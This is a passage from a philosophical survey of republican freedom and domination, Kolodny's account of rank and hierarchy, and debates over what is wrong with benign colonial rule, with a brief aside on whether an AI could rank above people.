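Ingham and Lovett also argue that not every preference a person could conceivably have should count, which changes how their account treats reliable good will. If every such preference counted, you would not be free even of your flatmate, because he could conceivably be deranged enough to accept years in prison to keep you from leaving the house. They call the view that such possibilities always count "strong republicanism", and reject it as hopelessly demanding. List and Laura Valentini hold that the mere possibility of a constraint makes a person unfree. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2019) make a similar objection to this view, arguing that it implies unfreedom is everywhere.

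Ingham and Lovett therefore propose that we can ignore a possible preference if nothing important would change once it became common knowledge that the person doesn't have it. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose someone announced to the whole town that your flatmate isn't willing to go to prison to keep you indoors. Nobody would do anything differently, because everyone was already acting as if this were true. So on their proposal, your flatmate doesn't dominate you.

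A slaveholder who wants to stop a slave from doing something only has to walk across a hot lawn and speak to the foreman. If it became common knowledge that he would never bother, the slave could stop trying to please him. So we can't ignore the possibility that he would bother, and he dominates the slave even if he never would.

Their best example is a husband in a society where the law lets him forbid his wife to take a job. He is gentle and would never do it, and she is certain of this. But employers don't know that, so they don't try to recruit her. She expects this, so she has less reason to learn a trade, and schools have less reason to offer her a place. His legal power limits her life even though he has never used it and doesn't intend to. All of this would change if everyone knew what he was like.

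Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, argue that this example doesn't separate domination from probability. There is no chance that the husband will stop her, but employers are likely to turn her away. If their behaviour is part of what makes her unfree, we should include it when we estimate her chance of being able to work. The liberal measure then gives the same result. This objection seems right. The husband's unused power harms her by making other people close options she would otherwise have had.

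Jafarov and Huseynli also describe a wife who is terminally ill and so depressed that she doesn't care whether she can leave the house, and nobody else cares either. Her husband is gentle, but the law allows him to lock her in. If it became common knowledge that he never would, nothing would change, so by Ingham and Lovett's test we can ignore the possibility that he will. Yet only his own wishes restrain him, which is enough to count as domination on their definition. The two published a rejoinder the same year, *Three Errors about Republicanism*. The test could perhaps be repaired by asking what would change for someone who still wanted to go out, though it would then depend less on how people actually behave.

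The important case, however, is a kindly master whose kindness is already common knowledge. Announcing it would change nothing, so by the test we can ignore every possible version of him that would interfere, and he doesn't dominate his slaves. Ingham and Lovett say that a benevolent master still dominates, but they rely on background assumptions about masters and slaves under which people have reason to wonder what a master might do. Without those assumptions, their view implies, like Carter and Kramer's, that he doesn't dominate. It probably implies the same about the giant once all the villagers have stopped thinking about her.

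Republicans must therefore either keep Pettit's strict requirement of an external check, and accept that a perfectly reliable giant takes away everyone's freedom, or ignore threats that no longer affect anyone's behaviour, and accept that a stronger party can stop dominating people just by being good and having everyone know it. The second choice gives more believable results, but it gives up the claim that made the kindly master a powerful example. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be achievable but finds its requirement of protection too vague to settle the question, and this choice is one case where that vagueness matters.

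### Power and expected welfare

On the welfare-only view, a master's power ultimately matters because of how it can be expected to affect people's lives, not because of how many combinations he leaves open. To work out the expected effect, we multiply each harm he might do by its probability, then add any harm his power does to people in the meantime.

Those costs can be large even if he never does anything. Insecure people find it hard to plan, and they put effort into pleasing someone when they could be doing something useful. Boccacci compares a woman whose husband becomes violent whenever he drinks with a worker whose boss might dismiss her. The woman can arrange to sleep elsewhere when her husband goes to the bar. The worker has never been dismissed by this boss, so she has little basis for guessing when it might happen. The woman may well be worse off overall, but the worker suffers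 more from this kind of uncertainty. Options that people don't currently want also have some value to them because, as Carter argues, we are bad at predicting what we will want. Even a non-smoker might one day be glad of the freedom to smoke.

A small probability of harm can still mean a large expected harm. If a kind master has a constant one per cent chance of turning cruel each year, there is about a 40 per cent chance that he will have turned within fifty years. With a yearly chance of one in a thousand, the figure is still about 5 per cent. That is a terrible risk if he could ruin the lives of everyone under him and they could do nothing about it afterwards. So someone who cares only about welfare can want strong checks on a ruler who has behaved perfectly for decades, until the checks do more harm to welfare than they can be expected to prevent. A republican would have a reason to want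 checks even beyond that point.

It is hard to say what that reason is. Lovett and Pettit report that republicans usually value non-domination because it improves the well-being of the person who has it, though Rainer Forst defends it on Kantian grounds instead. Freedom from an ordinary master would clearly give his slaves security, the ability to plan, and relief from having to flatter anyone. But if a master is certain to stay kind, and everyone knows it, his slaves already have all of these. A republican can say that independence is a part of well-being in its own right. That could be true, but the example of the kindly master was supposed to persuade us of it, and it can't do that if only people who already believe it react to the example as intended.

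Defenders of the welfare-only view can also explain why the example bothers people. Every real master might change, so we have good reason to be alarmed by anyone with that much power, and we may stay alarmed even when told to imagine a master who is certain never to change. This explains some of the reaction, but less of the feeling that belonging to another person is degrading, which doesn't obviously depend on fear. Simpson, who sympathises with Kramer here, considers a slave who knows that his master will never interfere, and so has no reason to be obsequious. Something is still wrong with their relationship, but Simpson suspects that it has to do with rank and not with freedom.

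## The view that the harm lies in inferior standing

A slave whose master will certainly never interfere may have nothing to fear and no option closed to him, but he still has somebody above him. Niko Kolodny thinks our real objection is to being beneath someone. He set out the argument in "Being under the Power of Others", a chapter in Elazar and Rousselière's collection *Republicanism and the Future of Democracy*, and then at length in *The Pecking Order*. In the book, Kolodny (2023) uses this objection to explain many familiar political ideas, including the objections to paternalism and corruption.

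In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny describes three ways to stand below someone. They may have more power over you than you have over them. They may have more authority, which here just means the ability to give orders that people generally follow. Or they may get more respect, courtesy and help from the people around you both. Power in this sense includes the ability to withhold things as well as to interfere, so it covers the person who can decline to drive a disabled patient to the clinic. Pettit's definition seems to miss that person's power.

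### Complaints that need a boss

Kolodny argues by elimination. We owe each other some help in leading a good life, such as clean water and an education, and we must not invade each other's bodies or property. He looks for complaints that neither duty can explain, and finds several in the workplace.

Suppose a boss has equally good business reasons to fire an employee and to keep him, so neither choice would be wrong. The boss tells him, "Wash my car or you're fired." This seems to wrong the employee, even though it gives him an option he would have lacked if the boss had simply fired him, and nobody has touched him or his property. Kolodny explains this by arguing that the employee already has a complaint about being under the boss's power, and that the boss can answer this complaint only by using that power for the purposes of the job.

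In another example, two equally deserving workers want overtime, and the firm has no reason to prefer one way of allocating it. If the boss gives neither of them any, neither has much to complain about. If he gives one of them two hours and the other none, the other has a complaint, despite being no worse off than if neither had got any. The favouritism matters because he is their boss. In other settings we don't object to it, and a driver who picks up one hitchhiker doesn't have to pick up the next.

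Someone who cares only about welfare could reply that bosses who can trade jobs for favours will end up abusing people, so we need a strict rule against it. That is a good reason for the rule, but it doesn't explain why the employee washing the car has a grievance of his own even if no other boss ever does the same. Misuse of the firm's property doesn't explain it either, because the boss would seem just as wrong if he owned the firm. Kolodny calls his own explanation a conjecture, and someone could still deny that the employee has any grievance beyond the risk of worse treatment. But the case for rank is stronger here than in the example of the kindly master, because we don't have to set aside a history of whippings and kidnappings to judge it.

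### Why Kolodny gives up on non-domination

Republicans can say that the boss dominates both employees. Kolodny objects that if domination is the problem, even a good state can't solve it. In his reply to the book, Pettit traces this argument partly to the assumption that any will can dominate, including that of a company or a state.

Like Simpson, Kolodny argues that citizens who can jointly keep the state in check can also dominate any one of them. He adds that if they turned against you, they wouldn't have to act themselves, because they could stop restraining the state and let it act against you. Adding another check on the citizens would raise the same problem.

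Pettit's latest answer to the coalition problem distinguishes groups that can make new plans from groups that can only carry out plans they already have. A town council can work out what to do about an unfamiliar danger, while the lifesavers it hires have only set plans, such as one for a swimmer with cramp and another for a swimmer caught in a current. Pettit thinks citizens are like the lifesavers. They have plans for voting a government out and for challenging it in court, but no plan for persecuting a neighbour or for all ceasing to check the state at once. Similarly, drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to organise an attack on cyclists.

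Pettit's answer, like his earlier one, is less convincing for an unpopular minority. Voting gives a majority a ready-made plan for acting together, and the majority can use it to elect a party that has promised to make life harder for the minority. Pettit relies on constitutional limits to prevent this, but he also expects the people to uphold those limits.

Kolodny thinks his own view avoids the problem. If you object to being subject to a will that isn't yours, the state would have to make its commands ones you give yourself, which it can't do for everyone when citizens disagree. But if you object to being subject to a superior, the power over you can remain someone else's as long as it is no longer a superior's. Kolodny regards ranking a person against an institution as a category mistake, so he doesn't think a state can be anyone's superior. He thinks the danger comes from its officials,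 because the state is also, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

### What makes a hierarchy tolerable

Kolodny lists "tempering factors" that make an inequality of power less objectionable or remove the objection. According to Pettit, the inequality matters less if it is brief, applies only in some contexts, restricts people only a little, or is easy to escape. It also matters less if egalitarian rules govern it or if the parties are equals in some deeper way. A driving instructor can order you to stop the car, but only for an hour a week, and you can find another instructor. The kindly master's slaves can't leave, and his power covers their whole lives. His kindness makes their lives better, but it doesn't add any of these factors.

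An ordinary sale also avoids the problem, because the seller can push the price up one day and the buyer can push it down another, and neither has to obey the other afterwards. A worker, by contrast, agrees to obey an employer in exchange for pay. Kolodny points out that traffic laws let drivers choose where to go, while a dispatcher tells them where to go and when to arrive.

Most of the tempering factors are missing from our relations with the state. It has great power over us, and we can usually leave one state only by moving to another. So Kolodny also requires that an official's office exist for reasons that don't depend on the interests of whoever holds it, and that the official use only as much discretion as those reasons require. You are subject mainly to a judge's office when she gives you the sentence that the law and the facts support, but to the judge herself if she adds a year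 because you once insulted her brother.

He also wants officials to live under their own decisions and to answer to the citizens, who should have equal opportunities to influence them. Kolodny thinks formal voting meets this last condition if each vote would have the same chance of being decisive when every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He admits that even a heavily gerrymandered system could pass this test. He also leaves open whether officials could avoid being anyone's superior without citizens having equal influence. So a well-behaved government that isn't democratic might be acceptable on his view, though not on Pettit's.

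Pettit's main objection is that the view makes it too easy for goodwill to end subordination. On his reading of *The Pecking Order*, greater power puts one person above another only if it shows up in how they relate to each other, for example if the stronger person uses or welcomes the power, or the weaker person responds to it with fear or gratitude. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If he were entirely well-meaning and regretted having that power, he would apparently stop being her superior, even if the law stayed the same. Nora could also end her subordination by becoming indifferent or defiant. Pettit draws the uncomfortable conclusion that people who fail to do this could be to blame for their own subordination.

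The same reasoning raises a problem for the example of the kindly master. Suppose he hates owning people and never gives them an order, and they neither fear him nor feel grateful to him. By this account, he no longer ranks above them. Yet we would expect the view that mastery is wrong because it makes people inferior to apply even to the best-behaved master.

One answer is that rank also depends on other people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination points out, one person's decision to treat you as an equal won't change how society regards you. Employers and neighbours would still see Nora as a wife under her husband's authority, and the slaves would still legally be property. Nora and the slaves would still have a complaint against their society, even if they had none against Torvald or the master. This is a good answer for slavery and marriage, but it wouldn't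 apply to people ruled by a party whose power didn't depend on such a social arrangement.

Kolodny could instead use the simpler account in his workplace paper, in which having greater ongoing power over someone can be enough to make them your inferior. That would let him condemn the regretful master, but it would also bring him much closer to the republicans, since he too would be objecting to power that nobody uses or welcomes.

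### Power without rank

A 2018 example from Andreas Schmidt helps to separate being at someone's mercy from being beneath them. In a town of evenly matched gunslingers, everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first almost certainly kills, and afterwards nobody takes revenge and no law punishes the killer. Equal power normally provides some protection because each side can threaten to hit back, but here it doesn't. In Schmidt's view, the gunslingers all dominate one another.

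MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, replies that counting equal but unchecked power as domination would force us to revise the idea quite radically. We could no longer describe domination as subordination, or as having a master. We would also lose much of what seems to unite the kindly master, the decent husband in a patriarchal society and the benevolent despot, since all of them have someone beneath them. It would also be harder to claim that domination is always objectionable, because MacRae thinks some such cases give nobody that kind of complaint.

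MacRae's argument is persuasive about subordination, but less persuasive when he says we would have to stop associating domination with pressure to ingratiate oneself or with being unable to look others in the eye. The gunslingers have excellent reasons to be polite to one another, and by Pettit's eyeball test they all have good reason for fear. Republicans could also accept the revision, as MacRae acknowledges. What is bad about living in the town matters more than whether we call it domination.

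Most of what is bad about a town where everyone has a gun is the danger. Suppose everyone knows for certain that nobody will ever shoot. Then it is hard to see what anyone has to complain about. Now suppose only one person has a gun, and everyone is just as certain that he will never fire it. If this is worse, the reason must be the inequality, since people are in no more danger than before and were already exposed to one another's will. The change may seem slightly worse, but it seems much worse if the townspeople start stepping aside for the owner and asking his permission. This suggests that we mind the imbalance mostly when it starts to give someone a higher standing.

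The political theorist Dorothea Gädeke denies that a mugger with a knife in an empty park dominates his victim, even though he has more power over the victim than most bosses have over their staff. Her reason is that his power comes from an opportunity and doesn't reflect any difference in status. Pettit, by contrast, thinks that someone with very little power in general can still dominate you when he gets the chance. Kolodny takes Gädeke's answer as evidence that her theory is really about hierarchy. On Kolodny's own view, a single encounter is too brief to make the mugger anyone's superior, and the victim's complaint is about the attack.

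The attack makes it hard to tell whether the imbalance matters too, so suppose the man never attacks. He follows you across the park, changes his mind and goes home, and you never find out. You were in danger for five minutes, but it is hard to believe that his being stronger than you during that time was a further harm to you.

But this may only be because it was so short. Suppose that he follows you every evening for years, that he is certain to go home each time, and that everyone else still looks down on him. Gädeke's view presumably implies that he doesn't dominate you, since nothing in the society ranks him above you. Kolodny's simpler account might imply that he now ranks above you in one respect, because his power over you is ongoing. So the two views disagree about whether lasting power is itself a kind of rank, or whether rank also needs the support of a wider social order.

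People can also be ranked as inferior without an imbalance of power. Kolodny imagines a law that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Neither group is safer or more powerful as a result, but the law still treats white people as mattering more, and Black people could object to that even if everyone had the same power over everyone else.

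### Would it be better to weaken the strong?

If it is bad in itself to stand beneath someone, we could apparently improve things by weakening the people at the top, even if nobody else benefited. This is a version of the levelling-down objection, usually raised against the view that unequal wealth is bad in itself. Suppose a water manager decides when each farmer in a dry valley may irrigate, and everyone gets better harvests than they would under any system of shared control. If the manager were removed, nobody would stand above the farmers, but everyone would have less to eat.

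Kolodny's conditions don't require this. They allow an unequal office if it serves impersonal reasons, such as everyone's interests, at least as well as any alternative, and better than any alternative without a similar inequality. The manager's job meets these conditions as long as the manager uses it only to distribute water. Kolodny defends having bosses similarly. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he notes that negotiating a separate contract for every task would be expensive, so having someone direct the work can benefit everyone.

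The objection still has some force when an inequality doesn't benefit everyone. In the overtime example, giving hours to neither worker would remove the second worker's complaint, but it would make the first worse off without otherwise benefiting the second. Kolodny would answer that the complaint is about the boss's excessive discretion, so a rule, such as taking turns, is a better solution. But if the boss had to either favour one worker or give overtime to nobody, the view would imply that there is some reason to give it to nobody.

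This doesn't seem absurd, because Kolodny thinks other considerations can outweigh the objection to inferiority. The second worker might also gain something by no longer being at the mercy of the boss's preferences, though it's less clear whether that would make the worker's life better. If it wouldn't, then on this view we should sometimes take a benefit away from one person to avoid wronging another whose welfare wouldn't improve. People who accept that you can wrong someone by secretly reading their diary should find this easier to accept than people who think only welfare counts.

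### Being better and being above

On Kolodny's view, superior ability becomes a problem only when it turns into power or authority, or wins someone regard they haven't earned. A neighbour who plays chess far better than you do is not your superior in his sense, because her skill gives her no power over you and she has earned any regard it brings her. Authority requires orders, so a doctor doesn't have it just because you usually follow her advice. If she were right about everything, you might follow all of her advice, and an outsider would find it hard to tell it from orders, but you could still ignore it without her punishing you.

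Kolodny restricts rank to individual human beings, which raises a harder question about AI. He thinks it makes little sense to ask whether you are the equal of Indonesia or Procter & Gamble. He also traces our dislike of subordination to the pecking orders of other social animals, as transformed by language and self-consciousness. Applying these remarks to AI extends them beyond the institutions he had in mind, and he might not accept the results.

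An AI system is in some ways more like a person than like Indonesia, because it can talk to you individually, give you orders and detect whether you obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes warehouse and delivery work in which algorithms assign workloads and can cut workers' hours or dismiss them, and the workers usually can't contest these decisions. Such software already has something like power and authority in Kolodny's sense. People could also come to treat an AI with more respect than they show one another. If rank consists only of power, authority and regard, it seems an AI could outrank us.

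Kolodny could say that rank also requires both parties to be the kind of being that can be equals. That would explain why a storm can't be your superior, however much damage it does. An AI might be able to rank above us if it were a person in the morally important sense, which may not require being human. An AI that was only a complicated tool could not rank above us, even if it had the same power.

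The tool would also meet one of Kolodny's conditions unusually well. He wants officials to keep their private interests out of their work, so that people are subject to the office and not to whoever holds it. If an AI had no interests of its own and nobody controlled it, people would be subject only to the office. On Kolodny's view, they would have less reason to feel inferior under its rule than under a human official with the same powers, so anyone who thinks the AI's rule would be worse must be objecting to something other than rank.

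## What was wrong with colonial rule apart from its cruelties

People can object to a ruler they neither fear nor feel inferior to, simply because they want to run their own country. Colonial rule is the natural place to look for this objection because so many people have made it. But the objection is hard to isolate, because colonisers usually gave people many other reasons to complain. In the Congo Free State, for example, the cruelty is enough to explain what was wrong, without a theory of self-determination.

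Suppose officials from overseas take over the government of an island. They kill nobody and take nobody's land. They collect modest taxes, spend the money on the island, run honest courts, and ship in grain when the harvest fails. The islanders never asked them to come and can't vote them out. Have the officials wronged them?

### Good government from abroad

John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, thought that officials like these might be helping the islanders. In *On Liberty* (1859), he defended despotism as a way of governing "barbarians", provided the ruler aimed to improve them and succeeded. *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (Ypi 2013) quotes a similar passage from his essay on non-intervention, where he wrote that for nations that were still barbarous, it was "likely to be for their benefit that they should be conquered".

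Mill thought that these peoples lacked the abilities needed for self-government. Citizens have to keep to shared rules and act for the sake of distant goals, and he wrote that the minds of barbarians "are not capable of so great an effort". His argument doesn't justify foreigners who govern for profit, or who stay after their subjects have learned to govern themselves. But the foreigners decide when their subjects are ready, and they have good reason to keep finding them unready. Three centuries earlier, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria had discussed a similar argument for ruling the peoples of the Americas. Ypi points out that Vitoria was more careful than Mill, because he granted these peoples' supposed incapacity only for the sake of argument.

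Mill was wrong about the minds of whole peoples, but the island's officials could defend their rule without relying on his claims. The American sociologist Michael Hechter argued in *Alien Rule* (2013) that foreign rulers can be legitimate if they govern competently and fairly. One of his examples is medieval Genoa, where feuding families brought in an outsider, called the podestà, to run the city. On this view, the islanders may be as capable as anyone, but the officials happen to govern better than the local alternatives.

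Genoa is good evidence that foreign rule is not wrong merely because it is foreign. But the Genoese hired their podestà for a limited term and could hire somebody else afterwards. They controlled his power in much the same way as Andrea controls Bob's power over her alcohol cupboard, and the islanders have no such control. The word "legitimate" is also ambiguous. Sociologists often use it to mean that people accept a government as rightful, but people can accept a government that wrongs them.

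### A marriage that someone else arranged

Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong even when it is benign, because colonisers create and maintain a political association that denies its members "equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation". They can do this by imposing the association on people who haven't agreed to it, or by giving those people less say in it than the colonisers have. Most real colonisers did both, and so do the officials on the island. But Ypi thinks imposing the association would be wrong even if everyone got an equal vote the next day.

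She compares this to forced marriage. Suppose your parents make you marry a man who drinks, hardly listens to you, and runs the household harshly. Later they see their mistake, end the marriage, and make you marry someone richer, more sophisticated and better regarded. The second husband is an improvement, and it may even be good that the first marriage is over. But your parents have wronged you again in the same way, because you still had no say in whom you married or how you would live together. If Ypi is right, Hechter's competent and fair foreign rulers are like the second husband. Their good qualities are a reason to prefer them to worse rulers, but don't remove the wrong of imposing rule on people who had no say in it.

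Ypi avoids the obvious explanation that colonisers wronged people by taking their land, partly because defenders of colonialism had theories about land too. John Locke thought that people came to own land by cultivating it. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century writer on international law, argued that Europeans could lawfully settle in North America because its peoples "rather ranged through than inhabited" it. On a more modern theory, a state has a right to its territory because it governs justly, but that seems to let a just state take over an unjust one. Some colonisers also took little land at first. The East India Company worked alongside Indian authorities for around two centuries, using trading posts and commercial privileges they had agreed to.

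Following Immanuel Kant, Ypi holds that groups who come into contact have a duty to form a fair political association, but that neither side may force the other into it. For example, if Lina wrongly refuses to discuss terms with Susan, Susan still may not assault her to make her talk. A signature isn't enough to show agreement, either. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, Māori chiefs ceded all the rights and powers of sovereignty to Queen Victoria. In the Māori text, they gave up "the government over their land" but kept the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship", which seems close to sovereignty.

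On Ypi's account, independence isn't always necessary to end colonial injustice, and it isn't always enough. She thinks France currently does no injustice to Guadeloupe and Martinique, whose residents are French citizens with full political rights. She thinks justice is still missing where a former colony is independent in name but depends on France in almost all economic and political matters. Her concern is how the parties relate to each other, and that relationship could be just even if a people had no state of its own.

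On Ypi's view, being attached to a place gives people no right to keep others out, so newcomers may be able to claim some of the land. She accepts that desperate and unarmed visitors may use land that the residents don't need for essential purposes, but adds that their claim is provisional and that they may not build a government on it. *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism* (Weltman, 2024) lists the philosopher Cara Nine among those who have explored whether views of this kind could justify settler colonialism. For example, a thousand herders might need far more land to go on herding than they need to survive. If ten thousand farmers arrive and everyone gets an equal vote on how to divide the land, the herders will probably lose their way of life, even though the procedure is fair.

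Weltman thinks colonialism is wrong only because of its terrible effects. He accepts that settlers would sometimes be justified in claiming inhabited land and setting up a government there. In his example, a famine drives a group of Afghans to claim part of Colorado so that they can grow food. They set up a peaceful democratic government that respects everyone's rights, including the Coloradans'. Weltman thinks the Coloradans might have no complaint like the ones that colonial subjects had against empires.

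But the famine explains only why the Afghans may take the land. They could farm it under Colorado's existing government, so it is less clear why they may replace that government with their own. If they had arrived well fed and done the same thing, most people would think the Coloradans had a serious complaint, however good the new government was.

### Whom does a peaceful takeover wrong?

In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, Valentini (2015) imagines that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada without asking. Sweden governs reasonably justly, and Canadians keep their civil liberties, their social services and an equal right to take part in politics. Sweden still seems to have done something wrong. Valentini argues that Ypi's account of what is wrong with colonialism can't explain this, because it doesn't satisfactorily identify whom Sweden has wronged.

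If Sweden wrongs each Canadian by governing them without their consent, then Canada also wrongs most Canadians, and Sweden most Swedes, because they never consented to their own governments. Ypi expected this objection. She compares ordinary citizens to children in a family, who don't choose their parents but will eventually help run the household, and colonial subjects to people in a forced marriage. But Valentini can reply that the Canadians in her example have the same rights under Swedish rule as the Swedes do. If a share in governing is what makes a government acceptable, these Canadians have one, so Ypi needs another explanation of what Sweden did wrong.

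Valentini also tries some weaker conditions. If a government has to follow the will of everyone it governs, then every outvoted minority counts as colonized. If people only have to endorse their membership of the state, then Sweden counts as a colonial power if even a few Swedish anarchists reject theirs. We also don't usually think that controlling people without their consent is always wrong, since a police officer doesn't need an attacker's permission to stop an attack.

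Sweden might instead wrong Canada itself, as a collective agent with a will of its own. But then anyone who took over a brutal dictatorship would wrong the dictatorship, even if its people welcomed them. Valentini, like Kolodny, thinks individuals are what ultimately matter, so a state's will should count only if the state serves its members' legitimate interests. Canada could then complain, because it is reasonably just. Many colonised societies probably weren't, and Valentini says the same of their colonisers. She concludes that either there is no special wrong in taking over a political community, or there is one that few if any real colonies suffered.

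She can explain why the Swedish takeover still bothers us even if there is no such wrong. Real takeovers are nearly always violent and greedy, so we have learned to condemn them all, even when someone describes a harmless one. Defenders of the welfare-only view explain our reaction to the kindly master in a similar way. Her explanation could well be true, but we would expect the same reaction if peaceful takeovers really were wrong, so the reaction doesn't favour either side.

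Van Wietmarschen (2018), in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*, replies that Valentini has left out the possibility that the colonisers stand in an unequal relation to the colonised people taken together, as a plurality. Neighbours who meet every week to play football in a park have no constitution or collective will. But if someone fences off the pitch, it seems natural to say that he has wronged them together, and not just each of them separately. This fits how people talk about colonies, and it lets the islanders complain even if they never had a respectable state. The view leaves open which people belong to the plurality, and what they lose together that none of them loses alone.

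Renzo (2019) gives a more specific answer in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*. In his example, he and his wife want to decide together how to raise their children. If they disagree and you force them to follow the plan he prefers, he gets the upbringing he wanted for his children, but you have still wronged him, because he wanted the decision to be theirs. In the same way, a Canadian could lose something if Sweden imposed on Canada the policy she had voted for.

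This is probably the best way out of Valentini's dilemma, because it explains how an individual can have an interest in a group's decision without agreeing with it. But people have this interest only if they care about deciding together. Renzo accepts that if a foreign power colonised France, French citizens with no commitment to the French political community would not suffer the distinctive wrong of colonialism, though they would suffer any murder and theft that came with it.

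### Who writes the laws

Anna Stilz, another political philosopher, gives a different account of what people lose. In Valentini's summary, Stilz holds that individuals have an interest in "maker freedom", the ability to see the institutions they live under as their own creation and to affirm their part in them. Without it, they feel alienated from their government. The islanders might think the new roads are excellent and still see the government as something other people impose on them.

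Stilz gives this interest weight only if a society meets minimal standards of justice, such as protecting security, subsistence and freedom of speech. These standards don't include full democracy, so a people that didn't let everyone vote could still have a claim against conquest. Her answer to the Swedish anarchists is that people have a duty to take part in a minimally just state even if they don't want to. A colonial power might try to use the same argument if its own rule were just. The reply would have to be that the islanders can't affirm a government they had no part in making. That seems plausible for the islanders who remember the officials arriving, but it is less clear for their grandchildren, who might grow up thinking of the government as theirs.

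Stilz seems willing to accept that an illegitimate regime can become legitimate. According to Weltman, she argues that the United States had no legitimate authority over Hawaii when it took the islands, but has it now because it treats Hawaiians as equal citizens.

Renzo distinguishes being able to act from being the author of what you do. Someone in a coma can't act at all, while someone under hypnosis can open a safe, but the hypnotist made the decision. A political community can act as long as its members keep its institutions going, for example by paying taxes, obeying the law and cooperating with officials. It governs itself only if its decisions also come from its members. Renzo thinks colonisers leave the community able to act but take over the decisions, so the colony is like the person under hypnosis. His argument doesn't rely on how people feel about their government.

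The comparison also applies to colonisers who share power, because if a hypnotist controls only some of your thinking, you are still not the sole author of what you do. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika, set up a system of local authorities under traditional leaders, which he said would bring the people into government. This proved unrealistic, but Renzo thinks Britain would have wronged the Tanganyikans even if the system had worked.

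Many colonised peoples had already lived under local tyrants, who didn't let them make decisions either. Renzo replies that a hypnotist who takes control of you from another hypnotist still wrongs you. He counts colonialism and tyranny as different wrongs, because a coloniser takes over a people's decisions from outside, while a tyrant has too much influence over those decisions from within. He admits that the victims may not care about the difference, and they may be right not to, since in both cases someone else made decisions that should have been partly theirs.

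Renzo also tries to distinguish colonialism from annexation. He says an annexed community can no longer act at all, and compares this to putting someone in a coma. His example is Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which he says no commentator had called colonial. That argument is weaker now, because many people have described Russia's war in Ukraine as colonial since the full-scale invasion of 2022. But Renzo needs the distinction mainly to show that colonialism is wrong in a way that nothing else is. The islanders could have a serious complaint about losing control of their government even if annexed people have much the same complaint.

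Weltman argues that Ypi must in the end rely on the same kind of right to self-determination. In Ypi's marriage example, your parents wrong you by forcing you to marry, even if your husband then treats you as an equal. The lack of equal and reciprocal terms therefore doesn't explain the wrong, which is that a people should be able to choose its own government. Weltman objects that if this right is strong enough to rule out even a just takeover, it also seems strong enough to let a country turn away most immigrants. That would be a problem for people like Ypi who think that borders have limited moral importance.

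Weltman's reading of the marriage example seems correct, but the argument about immigration is less convincing. Immigrants who arrive gradually and each get one vote share decisions with the people already there, whereas the officials on the island make decisions instead of the islanders. Very rapid immigration could make this difference less clear, as it would for the thousand herders, but most immigration is far slower.

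### Treating a people as children

In *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue that accounts focused on political structure miss something more basic. Colonisers regarded colonised people as incapable of managing their own affairs, and so gave them the status of children or mentally incompetent adults. Agrawal and Buchanan call this the nonautonomy assumption, and argue that it made it easier for colonisers to rule, exploit and humiliate people. It describes Mill's view well.

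Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replies that Agrawal and Buchanan are answering a different question from Ypi, Stilz and Renzo. Ypi, Stilz and Renzo ask whether colonialism is wrong *per se*, that is, wrong even without the killing and exploitation. Agrawal and Buchanan are looking for its *fundamental* wrong, roughly the one that gave rise to the other serious wrongs. A benign colony might lack that fundamental wrong and still be wrong, just as someone who breaks into your house out of curiosity wrongs you even though greed is behind most burglaries.

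Weltman also doubts that the nonautonomy assumption was fundamental, because some colonisers seem not to have relied on it, at least at first. James I called the inhabitants of Virginia "Infidels and Savages" in his charter for the colony, but he also let the colonists mint coins to trade with them, so he must have thought they could do business. France invaded Algeria on the pretext that its ruler had hit the French consul in the face, which would have been less of an insult if the French had regarded the ruler as a child. Japan colonised Korea largely to protect itself and increase its influence, and the colonial government treated Koreans as potential citizens.

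The Virginian example is the weakest, since you can think people can haggle without thinking they can govern. Korea is better evidence. But the nonautonomy assumption could still explain how colonisers justified staying, even where it doesn't explain why they came.

The officials on the island might admire the islanders, consider them perfectly capable of self-government, and govern them anyway because they expect to do it slightly better. These officials are innocent if the wrong is a belief about the islanders, but guilty if it is giving capable adults the legal position of children. The second account is more useful for explaining what is wrong with benign colonialism, but it is also much closer to what Ypi and Renzo were already saying.

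*On Relational Injustice*, an article in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, argues that colonialism could be wrong even if it did more good than harm, but its argument has a similar limit. In its main example, the racist manager of a shelter turns a homeless man away on a freezing night, and the building later collapses and kills everyone inside. The man is better off because of the manager's racism, but he still has every reason to resent it. Likewise, even if a colony gained more from its railways than it lost in other ways, the colonisers may still have wronged its people. That is a strong reply to people who defend empires by weighing benefits against harms. But the article defines relational injustice as involving prejudice against a group, and it relies partly on any benefits being accidental or serving the colonisers' own interests. The officials on the island were not prejudiced,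 and the benefits they brought were neither accidental nor self-serving.

Agrawal and Buchanan connect colonialism with power imbalance in general. They argue that inequalities of power lay behind the nonautonomy assumption, outlasted the empires, and still lead strong parties to treat weak ones as less than equals. On this account, the imbalance is dangerous because of the attitudes and injustices it encourages, which is different from claiming that it is bad in itself.

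### If Columbus had sailed past

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination, citing the philosopher Corey Katz, describes an imaginary case in which Columbus sailed around the edges of the Americas without landing and never used his power to exploit or destroy the societies there. If this would not be a story of European domination, perhaps domination consists in what the strong actually do to people who can't resist. Katz (2017), in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*, calls this an "outcome" conception of domination and contrasts it with a "relational" one, like Pettit's, on which the relation between the parties can be enough for domination.

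Republicans can easily answer the example as it stands, because Columbus couldn't have conquered a continent with three small ships. Spain might one day acquire the power to do so, but Pettit himself distinguishes between having a power and being able to acquire it. To test the republican view properly, we have to give the fleet enough soldiers to conquer any island it passes, and a captain who knows it can.

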